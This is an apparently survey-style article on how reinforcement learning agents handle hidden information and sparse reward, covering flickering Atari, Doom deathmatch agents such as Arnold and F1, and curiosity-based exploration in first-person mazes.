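Flicker hides information only briefly. If each screen has a 0.5 probability of being blank, a run of blank screens lasts two steps on average, or about an eighth of a second at 15 decisions a second. Only about one run in 16,000 lasts a full second. In a first-person game, an enemy behind the character stays hidden for as long as the character looks elsewhere, possibly for the rest of the game.

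The missing information is also easier to reconstruct in Atari than in a first-person game. A Pong ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so a player who has seen it twice can predict where it will be a few steps later. An opponent in a shooter can stop, turn or pick up a weapon while out of view. A first-person player may also need information that has never been on the screen, such as the contents of an unexplored room, which the player cannot recover by remembering earlier frames.

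The largest difference is that the agent's actions do not affect flicker, so an agent in flickering Pong never has to decide whether looking is worth the time. An agent in a first-person game must constantly decide this, and turning to check one corridor means losing sight of another. Flicker is harsher in one respect, since it hides the whole screen at once, including the player's own position.

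Hiding random parts of the image can even help. In *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), agents learned four simulated control tasks from either complete images or images with random regions masked out. Masking improved learning on three tasks and made almost no difference on the fourth.

### Hiding part of the screen

Later experiments hid particular parts of a game, which is closer to what a first-person camera does. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) modified four Atari games and trained two agents on them. One agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what the game will do next, and practises inside it. DreamerV3 scored 60.7 in normal Breakout, but only 10.7 when the ball was visible in just part of the space between the bricks and the paddle. When it saw the screen only through a circle that moved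 at random every frame, it scored 1.9, about the same as random play.

These agents trained for only 100,000 steps, and the first agent's score on normal Breakout varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 41.9. The second agent, STORM, scored much lower on normal Breakout, at 24.2, and fell to 4.0 under the torch. More training might have narrowed these gaps, but the three hidden-screen versions of Breakout had the same order of difficulty for both agents.

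When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the right half of the Boxing screen 75% of the time, the agents responded by keeping their opponent in the left half. Players of first-person games do something similar when they back into a corner so that nobody can come up behind them. With half the screen hidden this often, DreamerV3's score fell from 84.2 to 61.7, a much smaller proportional loss than in Breakout. Hiding Boxing's score and clock didn't hurt DreamerV3, which scored 86.9.

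An agent's performance depends more on which parts of the screen are hidden than on how much is hidden. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recordings of people playing six Atari games to choose which parts of the screen to show an agent. On average, the agent saw about 16% of the screen. On a scale where random play is 0 and an agent with the full screen is 1, it averaged 1.10, which was not significantly different from 1 statistically. Agents that saw only the rest of the screen averaged 0.68. A first-person camera hides part of the world without any such selection, so it can hide what the agent needs.

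### The same game with full and partial view

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ten small 2D games that isolate the effect of hidden information. Most are based on familiar video, board or card games. Each game has a fully visible version and a partly hidden one, with the same rules, rewards, actions and image size. A player with perfect memory could reconstruct what the second version hides (in one game, with a probability of 0.9995 for each object). The best possible score is therefore essentially the same in both, so any drop in score comes from the difficulty of learning to remember.

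Wang and colleagues tested seven types of memory and an agent without any. The table gives scores at the easiest level for the memoryless agent and for the linear recurrent unit, or LRU, a type of recurrent network that had the best overall results:

| Game | Hidden in the partial version | LRU, full | LRU, partial | No memory, full | No memory, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | treasure and explosives after the first step | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
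| Breakout | the ball while it moves down | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Skittles | each falling block, half the time | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| BattleShip | results of earlier shots, except at the cursor | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| CartPole | cart and pole after the first step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Navigator is the closest of these to a first-person maze. The agent sees a map at the start and then only its own position, so it has to remember where the treasure is and plan a route around the explosives. The LRU lost about half its score even though the first screen had shown the whole map. At the hardest level, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.40. It lost nothing in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, because the screen kept showing how fast both were moving.

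Even brief flicker can hurt an agent's score badly when a single mistake ends the game. In Skittles, the agent has to avoid touching falling blocks, each of which is invisible half the time, and one touch ends the game. The LRU lost more than a third of its score there and did only a little better than the agent without memory.

Wang and colleagues define two measures that separate the effect of hidden information from the side effects of adding memory:

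- The observability gap is the score of an agent with memory on the full version minus its score on the partial version.
- The memory bias is its score on the full version minus the score of an agent without memory on the same version.

Averaged over all the games, the memory bias was negative for every type of memory, meaning that adding memory made agents worse at games where they could already see everything. In Breakout with the full view, for example, the LRU scored 0.77 and the memoryless agent scored 0.86.

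A negative memory bias, where an agent with memory scores lower even when nothing is hidden, may help explain why DRQN showed no systematic advantage on flickering Atari. In Beam Rider, DRQN scored 3,654 points below DQN with every screen visible. With flicker, DRQN lost 2,651 points (81% of its normal score) and DQN lost 5,237 (76%). DRQN's low flickering score is therefore a poor measure of how well it handled missing frames. The comparison is only approximate, since DQN also receives several frames, which give it a short memory.

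Memory can also confuse credit assignment. In the full versions, only the current screen should affect an agent's estimate of future reward, but Wang and colleagues found that screens from the first two-thirds of an episode also influenced it significantly. Adding noise to a single early screen in CartPole could change the agent's action 50 or even 100 steps later. A first-person agent needs a much longer memory, so irrelevant events have more time to interfere with its estimates and actions.

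Other comparisons also show that a partial view does not always lower scores. In the hardest version of BattleShip, the LRU scored 0.60 with the partial view and 0.47 with the full one. In simulated walking tasks, the type of network mattered more than the missing information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* found that recurrent agents with only part of the state often beat memoryless agents with all of it.

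The same work turned three DeepMind Lab mazes into flat grids, where the agent sees only the three-by-two patch of cells in front of it. This removes the 3D images but keeps the restricted view. All three recurrent or transformer-based methods outperformed a memoryless agent in two of the mazes, but none solved the third maze. There, the agent has to work out where it is and find a sparse reward, so the failure cannot be attributed to the restricted view alone.

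Changing how much an agent sees can unintentionally change other parts of the task. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) compares views of five by five cells, seven by seven cells and the whole grid in small 2D worlds. The local views turn with the agent, but the full view is a fixed map, so switching to it also changes how the agent has to represent directions.

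Hidden information affects people too. Human players averaged only 0.33 out of 1 on the partially observable versions of Wang and colleagues' games. A human-normalised score compares the agent with a person who has the same restricted view, so a low score means that the agent either handles the restriction worse than the person does or struggles with something else.

### Where Atari stands

In 2020, Agent57 became the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of Atari-57. It has a recurrent memory and learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on intrinsic reward. A separate controller learns which policy to use in each game and at each stage of training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained the memory on sequences of 160 steps, up from 80 in earlier agents, which helped most in the space game Solaris.

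Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The slowest games included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. It needed a discount factor of 0.9999 because the game penalizes missed gates only at the end. The last obstacles in Atari were mainly exploration and credit assignment, even though the games hide comparatively little information.

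Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that passed the human reference on all 57 games with 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. MEME builds on Agent57 but uses each stretch of play to train all 32 policies, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. It also calculates its learning targets from the current network instead of an older copy, so that the effect of a rare reward spreads faster. To keep this stable, it skips updates that would push its estimates too far from the older copy's. MEME needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57 in Skiing, the largest saving, and nine times fewer in Road Runner, the smallest.

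Many researchers now use a far smaller budget of 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play, as Barsainyan and colleagues did. Kapturowski and colleagues warn that this budget encourages work on games where exploration is easy, and they doubt that an agent can learn some of the other games from scratch with so little data.

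## Doom deathmatches from pixels

A first-person shooter hides more of the game than a flickering Atari screen does, and for longer, which makes memory important. Recurrent networks were already available when researchers began training agents on Doom in 2016, but adding one was not enough. The early agents struggled just as much to recognise enemies in plain view, and they scored kills too rarely to learn from them.

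### ViZDoom and its simple scenarios

*ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) adapted Doom for research. The platform renders nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, about 200 times the game's normal rate of 35. The game can pause until the agent chooses an action, and researchers can build scenarios with their own maps, rules and rewards. One maze, My Way Home, has become a test of exploration.

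In the basic scenario, the agent stands against one wall of a rectangular room, and a motionless monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot. It earns 101 points for a kill and loses 5 for a miss and 1 for every action. Kempka and colleagues trained a DQN that received only the latest frame, and it learned the task in about an hour and a half. An agent that made a decision on every frame averaged 51.5 points, while one that skipped four frames between decisions averaged 82.2. With 40 skipped frames, the average fell to 56.2 because the agent could no longer aim precisely. Kempka and colleagues considered this scenario closer to a 2D arcade game than to a true 3D world.

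Their second scenario is a maze with an acid floor that steadily drains the agent's health. To survive, the agent has to collect medikits and avoid vials of poison, both of which appear at random places. It earns one point per frame, up to 2,100 in a minute, and loses 100 if it dies. Kempka and colleagues added shaping rewards of 100 points for a medikit and −100 for a vial. After 29 hours of training, a DQN that received the last four screens as input averaged about 1,300 points, compared with 284 for standing still. It often turned left and right without settling on a direction. The four screens covered only about a second of play, so a medikit that left the view soon disappeared from the agent's input. This may explain the turning, although Kempka and colleagues did not test it.

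A deathmatch requires both shooting and navigation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, Hafner (2016) trained two agents, a DQN and an A3C agent with an LSTM, on a version in which monsters appear in a large hall with four side rooms. Both learned to aim at enemies and avoid walls, but neither scored well. When an agent turned towards one enemy and lost sight of another, it behaved as if the second had gone. The LSTM agent did this too, even after 16 million observations. Attacks from behind often ended the game. Some agents learned to slide backwards along a wall into a room with better weapons. Hafner never saw one do this to reach the health items, possibly because dying carried no penalty.

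### Arnold and the enemy on the screen

Lample and Chaplot built Arnold, the best-known early Doom agent. They started with a plain DRQN, which did well in scenarios where the agent could only turn or attack. In deathmatches it fired constantly, whether or not an enemy was in front of it. They tried penalizing ammunition use, but the agent kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large.

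This is what one would expect from an agent that cannot tell when a shot is likely to hit. Firing then has the same estimated value in every situation, and the penalty only determines whether that value is above or below zero. Lample and Chaplot concluded that their agent was failing to detect enemies, and they changed its training in three steps:

1. They modified the game engine to report, with every frame, whether an enemy was visible.
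2. They added a second branch to the network. The convolutional layers still fed the LSTM, which estimated Q-values, but they now also fed a few layers that predicted whether the frame contained an enemy.
3. They trained both branches together, so that errors in either one adjusted the convolutional layers they shared.

The LSTM never received the labels, and after training the agent played from the screen alone. Within a few hours of training, the network detected enemies with 90% accuracy. After 65 hours on a known map, the best kill-to-death ratio was under 2.0 for agents trained without the labels and over 4.0 for agents trained with them.

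These labels contain no hidden information, since a person can see whether an enemy is on the screen. The improvement therefore came from better image recognition, and it shows how much the plain agent lost by not using what was in view. Rewarding only kills is a poor way to teach recognition because the agent has to find an enemy, aim, and wait for a slow rocket to arrive before it gets any reward, whereas the labels provide a correct answer for every frame.

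Lample and Chaplot also trained a separate detector and fed its predictions into the LSTM, but this agent did no better than the original, so sharing the convolutional layers seems to have been essential. The method also worked badly with frame stacking. A DQN that receives several frames has to detect whether an enemy is in the last one, and its accuracy never rose above 70%.

### A second network for finding the fight

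A single network trained on the whole deathmatch tended to "camp", staying in one area and waiting for enemies. Lample and Chaplot therefore trained a second network just for navigation, an ordinary DQN whose only actions were moving forward, turning left and turning right. Their agent, Arnold, used this network when it detected no enemy or had no ammunition, and its fighting network the rest of the time.

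They tested Arnold against the game's built-in bots for 15 minutes on each map. These bots are scripted opponents that read positions directly from the game's data instead of looking at a screen. The results for unseen maps are averages over three maps:

| | Known map, fighting network only | Known map, both networks | Unseen maps, fighting network only | Unseen maps, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
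| Items collected | 14 | 46 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Kill-to-death ratio | 4.64 | 5.52 | 3.12 | 6.94 |

On the unseen maps, the navigation network more than doubled the kill-to-death ratio. The agent started with only a pistol on these maps, so it gained a lot from finding better weapons. But it died only six times per map on average, and two more would have reduced the ratio to about 5.4. On the known map, kills fell by 17%, and the ratio rose only because deaths fell even more. That map was small and full of bots, so an agent could meet plenty of enemies without looking for them.

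Arnold did better on the unseen maps than on its ten training maps, where the ratio with both networks was 4.58. Lample and Chaplot attribute this to the test maps having fewer stairs and changes of height, which mattered because the agent had never learned to look up or down. They also varied the wall textures at random during training, which helped the agent cope with new maps. Having many possible maps was therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least for an agent that mostly needed to keep moving and shoot visible enemies.

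### Shaped rewards and short histories

The score in these deathmatches is the number of frags, which is kills minus suicides. A player commits suicide by, for example, firing a rocket at a nearby wall. An untrained agent rarely scores a frag, so Lample and Chaplot added smaller rewards. The fighting network was rewarded for picking up items and penalized for losing health or using ammunition. The navigation network trained on a map without enemies. It was rewarded for picking up items and penalized for walking on lava. It also received a small bonus for the distance it had moved since the last step, which kept it from turning in circles.

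Unlike the safe kind of reward shaping, the distance bonus doesn't cancel out over a game. An agent that walks a long loop back to its starting point collects a bonus at every step, so in principle it could learn to run laps instead of collecting items. The bonus works only because running around a Doom map usually leads to items.

Lample and Chaplot also changed how they trained the recurrent network. Hausknecht and Stone had trained on every step of a sequence, including the first ones, when the network's memory was still almost empty. Arnold's fighting network used the first four observations of a sequence only to fill its memory, then trained on the next five. Longer sequences made the training data too repetitive, and shorter ones made it hard for the network to learn a good policy.

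At seven decisions a second, such a sequence covers about a second and a half. That is enough to follow a moving target, but it gives Arnold's recurrent network little chance to learn that an enemy who left the room ten seconds ago may come back.

### Arnold against people

Lample and Chaplot compared Arnold with 20 human players on the known map. In the first test, each person and the agent played separate three-minute games against ten built-in bots. The people averaged a kill-to-death ratio of 1.52, and the reported ratio for Arnold is 5.12. (Its listed averages of 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths give 5.52, so the printed figure may be a misprint.)

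Poor aim hurt the human players. On average, 3.6 of their 8.3 deaths were suicides, compared with 2.0 of Arnold's 5.0. Without suicides, the kill-to-death ratios would be about 2.7 for the humans and 9.2 for Arnold, so suicides explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from kills, since the humans averaged only 12.6 in the same time.

In the second test, people and the agent, Arnold, played against each other for five minutes. Arnold killed its opponent 8.0 times on average and was killed 5.5 times. The kill-to-death ratios were 1.33 for Arnold and 0.49 for the people. Suicides, which count as deaths, again widened the gap, with people averaging 3.2 and Arnold 0.5.

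These results show that Arnold could aim and react faster than average players on a small map it had trained on. They provide little evidence of how well it handled hidden information, because with ten bots on a small map, a new target soon appears whatever the player remembers. People also have little time in a game of three to five minutes to learn the map or the agent's habits.

### F1: easier opponents first

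*Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) describes F1, the agent that won on the known map at the first Visual Doom AI Competition in 2016. F1 had no recurrent memory. It received the last four frames, an enlarged copy of the centre of each frame, and its own health and ammunition. The enlarged centres improved its aim. F1 used a version of A3C and needed no labels for enemies.

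Training A3C directly on the competition map with eight built-in bots did not produce a sensible player. Wu and Tian therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks. The agent began on a flat square map with four pillars, against bots that moved at a fifth of full speed, had 40 health points instead of 100 and carried pistols. As the agent's frag count rose, training shifted towards faster and tougher bots with rocket launchers, and later to the competition map. Kills are more frequent against weak bots, so the curriculum is another way to deal with sparse reward.

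The curriculum did not replace reward shaping. Wu and Tian used these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Kill | +1 |
| Death | −1 |
| Each action, for merely staying alive | −0.008 |
| Each unit of health lost | −0.05 |
| Each unit of ammunition used | −0.04 |
| Each unit of health picked up | +0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition picked up | +0.15 |
| Each action while staying almost in place | −0.03 |
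| Each unit of distance moved | +0.00009 |

An agent that loses all 100 points of health and dies receives a total penalty of 6, six times the reward for a kill. The competition score didn't penalise ordinary deaths, so training encouraged F1 to be more cautious than the score required. Shaping also didn't always produce the intended behaviour. Wu and Tian's agents seldom picked up ammunition, even when they had run out, despite the generous reward for it. This was less of a handicap because players who die come back with fresh ammunition.

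In matches between Wu and Tian's own agents on the competition map, the version trained only on the flat map averaged 3.56 frags. It mostly stayed in one place and ambushed whoever came past. Training on both maps raised the average to 8.58. Hand-written rules, which sped up turning and freed the agent when it got stuck, raised the average to 10.65. The built-in bots averaged 0.48.

Wu and Tian also tested how much F1 used its short history. In a separate evaluation on the competition map, it averaged 10.34 frags with its normal input and 8.50 when all four frames were copies of the current one. With the frames in reverse order, the average fell to 2.39, so the agent did use motion. But with no history, it kept 82% of its score on this map and 98% on the flat map. An agent trained on single frames from the start might have done better than F1 did with copied frames. In this kind of deathmatch,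 a player can apparently score well by reacting only to the current frame.

### The competitions of 2016 and 2017

*ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), the organisers' report, covers the first two contests. Entrants could train their agents with any data, but during matches the agents received only the screen, including the display of health and ammunition. One track used a known map with rocket launchers, and the other used unseen maps with various weapons.

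In 2016, F1 won the first track with 559 frags to Arnold's 413, and IntelAct won the second with 256 to Arnold's 164. IntelAct predicted how measurements such as health and ammunition would change after each action, rather than estimating a single reward, and chose the action with the best combination of predicted changes. This let it learn from every change in those measurements without waiting for a kill. The most successful entries all addressed sparse reward in some way, through extra signals or a curriculum.

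Arnold died only five times in two hours of play on the unseen maps, mainly because a hand-written rule made it crouch all the time. None of the agents could aim up or down, and most had probably never met a crouching opponent in training, so their shots often missed. The organisers banned crouching the following year.

The 2017 agents were stronger. F1 entered again and finished fifth on the known map. The winner, Marvin, had first learned from recordings of human games and then trained against the built-in bots. It aimed no better than its rivals but collected far more medikits and armour. On the unseen maps, a new version of Arnold won with 275 frags to 273. Lample and Chaplot had replaced its separate navigation network with a rule that made the agent run straight ahead after standing still for about a second. The earlier network may have helped mainly by keeping the agent moving.

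In neither year did the organisers think the agents were close to human players. One of them could beat every 2017 entry consistently and by a wide margin, although it took some concentration. This does not contradict Arnold's results against 20 average players, because a practised opponent with enough time can find an agent's weaknesses and exploit them. *ViZDoom Competitions* describes several:

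- In both years, agents let enemies walk out of view without chasing them, as if they had no memory.
- In 2016, agents on the larger unseen maps often circled around one spot and waited for targets. They were also poor at defending themselves and escaping.
- In 2017, many agents fired at nothing. An enemy was in view for only 55% of the winning agent's shots on the unseen maps, and for 76% of the runner-up's. For human players the figure is usually close to 100%.
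- Some wall textures caused agents to fire wildly at the wall.

Only the first of these is clearly a failure to handle hidden information. The second could come from poor exploration as easily as from poor memory, and the last two are failures to recognise what is on the screen.

The organisers also considered deathmatches fairly easy compared with Doom's original single-player levels, where players have to find keys and switches to open doors. For 2018, they replaced the known-map track with a task where agents had to finish randomly generated levels of this kind.

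### Giving the agent a map

One way to help agents that lose track of what they have seen is to record it for them. In *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatti, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) gave a DQN a map as well as the first-person view. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is a robotics technique that builds a map from camera images while working out where the camera is. The map showed the agent's position and the walls it had seen so far. A separate detector marked on it the monsters, weapons and other items in view. Objects disappeared from the map once they left the view, since they might have moved or another player might have taken them.

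Bhatti and colleagues also tested perfect maps taken from the game's own data, which separates the value of a map from the errors made in building one. The reward was one point per kill, plus or minus a hundredth of a point for each health point gained or lost:

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DQN, view only | 3.45 |
| DQN, view and perfect map of walls and position | 6.62 |
| DQN, view and perfect map with visible objects added | 9.50 |
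| DQN, view and full map built during play | 6.91 |
| Improved DQN, view only | 5.69 |
| Human player | 45.00 |

Adding a map of the walls and the agent's position nearly doubled the reward. Some of that gain comes from memory, because the map kept walls that were no longer in view. Some probably comes from easier perception, because the map showed the shape of the visible surroundings, which a DQN would otherwise have to work out from a flat image. The next increase, from 6.62 to 9.50, came from marking objects that were already on the screen, so it had little to do with hidden information. An agent given a perfect map but no first-person view scored only 3.16.

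The improved DQN used two techniques that had raised scores on Atari, and it gained 2.24 points without any map. Giving the ordinary DQN a map of walls and position, built during play, added only slightly more, 2.42 points. Even the best map closed only about 15% of the gap between the ordinary DQN and the human player. Bhatti and colleagues' agents therefore lacked much more than a record of where they had been, although a stronger learning method might have made better use of the map.

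### What cheap simulation changed

In 2016, training a Doom agent took anywhere from hours to a week. Faster software later let researchers test whether the early agents had simply been trained too little.

Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, designed four maze tasks in ViZDoom that an actor-critic agent with a recurrent memory could learn in under 24 hours on mid-range hardware. Each agent trained on 200 million observations. In the simplest task, finding the exit of an unseen maze, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time in mazes of 7 by 7 cells and 79.8% of the time in mazes of 13 by 13. When it had to find an object and then return to its starting point, its success rate fell from 95.1% in the smaller mazes to 52.9% in the larger ones.

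An agent that remembered its route should find its way back more easily than it found the object. In the largest mazes, the agent got back only about two-thirds of the time after finding the object, assuming the object is about as hard to find as the exit. Some of these failures may be due to the time limit, which covered both parts of the trip. Larger mazes also combine several difficulties, since they have more states, hide more from the agent and delay the reward for longer.

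Another task kept the maze at 5 by 5 cells and changed only the number of objects the agent had to collect in a fixed order. On unseen mazes, the agent earned 93% of the possible reward with two objects, 86% with four, 52% with six and 8% with eight. With more objects, the agent has to learn a longer sequence and remember more locations, and collecting one out of order ends the game.

The recurrent memory did work when the task was simple enough. In a fourth task, a large red or green object in the middle of the maze showed which colour of item to collect, much like the cue in a T-maze. Beeching and colleagues recorded the agent's memory during play and saw it change abruptly at step 21, when the object first came into view. From reward alone, the agent had learned to explore until it saw the object and then collect items of one colour.

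They also varied the number of training mazes. With 16 or 64, the agent learned those particular mazes and got worse at new ones as training went on. With 256, it did as well on new mazes as with 1,024. The number of possible mazes is far larger, so the agent evidently learned ways of searching that carry over to new mazes.

*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) increased the amount of practice much further. It runs the game, chooses actions and updates the network in separate processes, arranged so that none waits for long. On one 36-core machine with a single graphics card, it trained on about 147,000 frames of Doom a second. IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind system, managed about 11,000 on the same machine. Sample Factory was slightly slower on the Atari game Breakout, at 136,000 frames a second, so a 3D game does not have to be slower to simulate than a 2D one. On DeepMind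 Lab, which has more detailed graphics, it reached 42,000.

This speed let Petrenko and colleagues train agents on full deathmatches and one-on-one duels. The agents had almost all of a human player's controls, which allowed about 12,000 combinations, and chose an action every two frames so they could aim more precisely. Each agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, a little over two years of play. The final agents won every match against the built-in bots at the highest difficulty, with an average score of 80.5 to 12.6 in deathmatches. They won despite having only the screen and a few numbers such as their own health, while the bots had full access to the state of the game but used a poor strategy.

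However, the best agent trained against bots had adapted too closely to one type of opponent. Petrenko and colleagues also trained eight agents by self-play, in which they fought duels against each other. The best of these played 100 matches against the bot-trained agent, winning 78, drawing 19 and losing 3. Both had the same view of the game and the same number of training frames.

Agents trained through self-play still needed shaped rewards. They gained reward for kills and new weapons, and lost some for dying or losing armour. But the researchers no longer had to choose the size of each reward by hand. During training, the system randomly changed these sizes in the weaker agents, and replaced agents that won far too rarely with copies of the best one. It compared agents only by how often they won, so a shaping reward that led to pointless behaviour would tend to disappear.

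Petrenko and colleagues still rated their agents below expert human players, a stricter standard than the human reference score used for Atari. They also noted that the agents played without sound. An expert in a duel can work out where an opponent is by listening for shots and ammunition pickups. The agents therefore observed less of the game than a human player does.

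## Finding a distant reward in a first-person maze and in Montezuma's Revenge

In a Doom deathmatch, enemies seek out the agent, so even a poor player scores now and then. But in a maze with a single goal, the agent has no reward to learn from until it first reaches the goal, however fast the simulator runs. The ViZDoom maze My Way Home and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became standard tests of this problem. Both have very sparse reward, but only My Way Home has a first-person view, so comparing them helps to separate the difficulty of sparse reward from that of the first-person view.

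### My Way Home

The maze has nine rooms with corridors between them. A vest always lies in the same room, and the agent earns one point for reaching it and nothing for anything else. The game ends when the agent finds the vest or after 2,100 steps, which is one minute of play. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used three versions:

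- Dense: the agent starts at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them close to the vest.
- Sparse: it always starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route.
- Very sparse: it always starts in a room 350 steps away.

Even in the very sparse version, a perfect player needs only ten seconds to reach the vest. An agent that moves at random seldom reaches it and often gets stuck against a wall. The maze, the view and the actions are the same in all three versions, so for an ordinary agent the main difference is how easily it can find the vest by chance. Standard methods can solve the dense version, but in the sparse version an A3C agent with an LSTM had a success rate of 0%.

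Pathak and colleagues then gave this agent an intrinsic reward for surprise. The obvious measure would be the error in predicting the next image, but an agent with that reward could spend its time watching leaves move in the wind. They therefore measured surprise in learned features:

1. An encoder turns each observation o (here the last four frames) into a list of 288 numbers, φ(o).
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its errors train the encoder, which therefore has no incentive to keep details that do not help to identify the action.
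3. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(o').
4. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(o') − φ(o')‖²

Here η scales the reward. As the forward model learns to predict a room, the reward for staying there shrinks, and the agent gains more by moving on.

With this reward, the A3C agent reached the vest in 100% of games in the sparse version. TRPO, a different learning algorithm, averaged 26.0%, or 46.1% when combined with an earlier intrinsic reward called VIME. In the very sparse version, the curious agent scored perfectly in two of three training runs, while an agent without curiosity and one that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. Even without the vest, an agent trained on intrinsic reward alone often crossed the whole map.

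Three runs is a small sample, and later work shows that the results depend heavily on the details of the experiment. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) repeated the experiment with A3C and found that random network distillation, a method described below, failed in both of the harder versions. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods over ten runs each, using an improved form of DQN. Random network distillation came second. Only the paper's own method, which estimates how much a group of separately trained networks would disagree about an image, found the vest in every run of every version.

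Distance is only a rough guide to how hard a reward is to find. Zanger and colleagues found the sparse version of the maze harder than the very sparse one, although the route to the reward is shorter. They suspect this is because the agent starts in a side arm of the maze.

### How a first-person view upsets measures of novelty

An intrinsic reward works only if it is high in places the agent has not explored and low in places it has. Counting visits to each image fails in a first-person game because almost every view is new. Measures based on prediction can also fail in several ways.

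A first-person agent can see many different images from one place, so it can find novelty without exploring further. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues ran the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues in DeepMind Lab mazes, and the agent fired its gun until it ran out of ammunition. Each shot changed the picture in a way that was hard to predict. When Savinov's team removed the fire button, the agent tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the view most.

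The opposite error occurs when two places look alike. If an unexplored corridor looks like a familiar one, the forward model predicts it well and the agent gets no reward for entering. A single image is also a poor basis for choosing a route. Xu, Bugti and Verbrugge (2026), in *How Far Can We Go with Pixels Alone?*, built a hand-programmed controller that steers through commercial 3D role-playing games by detecting doorways and passages on the screen. It got through many parts of the levels but failed at visually ambiguous viewpoints.

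The best-known failure of agents that seek surprise is the "noisy TV". Suppose a maze contains a television, and the agent can press a button to show a random picture. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps being surprised and may stay in front of the screen forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a 3D maze. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

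Pathak and colleagues' encoder protects against only part of this problem. When they covered 40% of the Doom screen with white noise, their agent still achieved a perfect score in the sparse version, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled. The encoder could leave out the noise because it did not depend on the agent's actions. But it would keep a picture that changes when the agent presses a button, because the change helps to identify the action.

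Hidden information can have the same effect as a noisy television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that partial observability makes a predictable game look unpredictable. A forward model that receives only the current view cannot predict what lies behind the character, so turning round can remain surprising in a room the agent has searched many times. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the prediction error comes from randomness and leaves that part out of the reward. A noisy television hardly affected the resulting agent, but the tests used small 2D grid worlds. *GRIMGEP* (2020) tests agents in a first-person environment with three rooms and a television that shows any of 50,000 photographs.

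### Rewarding distance from remembered places

Savinov and colleagues based the reward on how many steps an observation was from earlier ones, instead of on how surprising it was. Changing the TV channel gives the agent a new picture, but that picture is only one step from the previous one, so it should earn no reward.

They trained a network to compare two observations and estimate whether an agent could get from one to the other within about five decisions. The training examples came from the agent's own play: pairs of images close together in time counted as reachable, and pairs far apart counted as unreachable. In each episode, the agent starts with an empty memory. At every step, the network compares the current observation with up to 200 stored ones and produces a score C between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the observation is close to something in memory. The intrinsic reward is

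b = α(0.5 − C)

where α sets its size. It is positive for observations far from anything in memory, and the agent stores an observation only if its reward exceeds a threshold.

In My Way Home, this method reached a 100% success rate in all three versions, at least twice as fast as prediction-error curiosity. The policy network had no recurrent memory. In a maze that never changes, an agent can apparently learn which way to go from each view, so the hidden information matters little once the agent has found the reward.

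Savinov and colleagues then moved to DeepMind Lab, where the layout and wall textures change in every episode. The agent has two minutes, earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, and then restarts at a random place. In the very sparse version, it never starts in the same room as the goal. Another version adds doors that lengthen the routes. They also measured how much of the map each agent covered when there was no goal at all. All agents used PPO and had the same budget of 20 million decisions, and the scores are averages over 30 runs:

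| Intrinsic reward | Sparse | Very sparse | Sparse, with doors | Map coverage, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Reachability, network trained during play | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| New map squares, from true coordinates | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

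When there was no goal to find, the agent rewarded for prediction errors covered less than half as much of the map as one with no intrinsic reward. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined. Such an agent may lose its incentive to explore before it first finds the goal.

Reachability's performance depends on the levels where its network learns what counts as close. When the network was trained on a level with a single room and fixed textures, the agent scored only 0.8 in the very sparse mazes, while an agent with no intrinsic reward scored 8.6. With a network trained on all the DMLab-30 tasks, the agent scored 19.3.

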